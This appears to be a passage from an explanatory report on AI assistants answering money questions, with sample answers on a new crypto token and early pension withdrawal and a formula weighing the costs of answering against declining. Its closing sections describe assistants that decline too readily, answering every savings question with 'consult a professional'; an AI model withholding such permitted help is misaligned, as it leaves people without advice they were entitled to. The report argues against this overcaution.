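> I can't give you a useful probability. The token has traded for only a week, and I couldn't find a complete count of how earlier launches turned out. Lists of tokens that still trade leave out those that collapsed, so they make new ones look safer than they are. Before you buy, it would help to know how much of the supply the founders hold, when they can sell it, and whether you could sell yours. I suggest spending only what you could afford to lose completely.

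The last sentence limits the damage however likely the token is to rise. The answer gives no probability because the assistant has neither a complete count of launches nor a record of well-calibrated guesses on similar questions.

An assistant that declines to give a forecast can still look up related facts. If the person asks which platform is safe to use, for example, it can check a regulator's register of authorised firms, which is more reliable than its memory. Recommending an exchange from memory would be another unsupported claim, like the forecast it declined to give. Raconteur reports that when testers asked for the safest way for a beginner to invest in cryptocurrency, Claude wrongly said that the exchange Binance was registered with the FCA. In 2021, the regulator had ordered Binance to stop regulated activities in Britain.

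### A pension tax rule

Some questions about numbers have nothing to do with base rates. Suppose a 54-year-old in Britain asks whether they can take £20,000 out of their private pension now. The assistant should look up the current rule on the government's website, then answer:

> You normally can't take money from your pension until you are 55. If you take it earlier, the tax charge can be as much as 55%, which would be £11,000 on £20,000. There are exceptions for serious ill health, and some older schemes allow an earlier age. The minimum age rises to 57 on 6 April 2028, which could affect you if you plan to wait. I'd be very wary of anyone offering to unlock your pension early. Pension Wise, a free government-backed service, can explain your options if you have a defined contribution pension.

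The assistant should link to the page it used and give the date it read it. This is much more useful than saying "I am 90% sure", because the person can check a link but not a percentage. The rule still may not fit this person's case, so the assistant can say which details would change the answer, such as ill health or the type of scheme.

This answer is longer than the other three. Length can raise trust without making an answer more reliable, but the extra sentences here give a limit, a deadline, exceptions and a warning, the kinds of detail that the models in Saturn's study most often left out. Several of the worst errors in that study concerned rules that a model could have checked.

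If the lookup fails, the assistant should say so and direct the person to Pension Wise. An answer based on training data is risky even if it reproduces the rule correctly, because a later budget may have changed the rule.

### The harm of declining

A wrong answer about a pension can cost someone thousands of pounds, but an assistant that declines too readily also does harm. We can use the threshold rule to weigh these harms if we measure both in money. If a right answer is worth *B*, a wrong one costs *C*, and declining has a value of zero, the assistant should answer when its chance of being right is above *C* / (*B* + *C*).

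If a right answer about a pension withdrawal is worth £500 to a saver and a wrong one costs £17,500, the charge in Saturn's example, the confidence threshold for answering is 17,500 / 18,000, or about 97%. For a budgeting question where a right answer is also worth £500 but a wrong one costs £100, the threshold is about 17%. A developer who used one threshold for every question about money would set it far too low for the pension question or far too high for the budgeting question.

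The assumption that declining costs nothing is often false, because people may act anyway. If someone who gets no answer makes a guess that is right with probability *h*, and the assistant would be right with probability *p*, the average benefit of answering is

(*p* − *h*)(*B* + *C*).

This is positive whenever *p* is greater than *h*, however high the stakes. If the assistant would be right about the pension 80% of the time and the saver's own guess would be right 50% of the time, answering leaves the saver £5,400 better off on average. But if the saver would otherwise leave the pension alone and call a free guidance service, answering leaves them £3,100 worse off on average. Whether the assistant should answer therefore depends on what people do after it declines, which none of these studies measured.

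The case for answering broad questions about saving is strong. Choukhmane and colleagues found that many people had little financial wealth at any age, and that following the models' advice would bring most of them closer to what economic theory recommends. Human advisers are expensive and can have conflicts of interest. After two pilots, the FCA's *Money Talks* (2025) also concluded that consumers seemed keen on some kind of automated support. An assistant that answered every such question with "consult a professional" would withhold fairly good advice that many people could not get elsewhere.

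Answering can also do harm that the formula leaves out. A fluent reply may persuade someone to stop looking, or to risk more money than they would on their own guess. People who can't afford an adviser may depend on free models, which met Saturn's standard less often than paid ones. Developers could reduce that gap by giving free models the same access to official rules and price records as paid ones, since looking up a pension age takes much less capability than reasoning through a complicated tax case.
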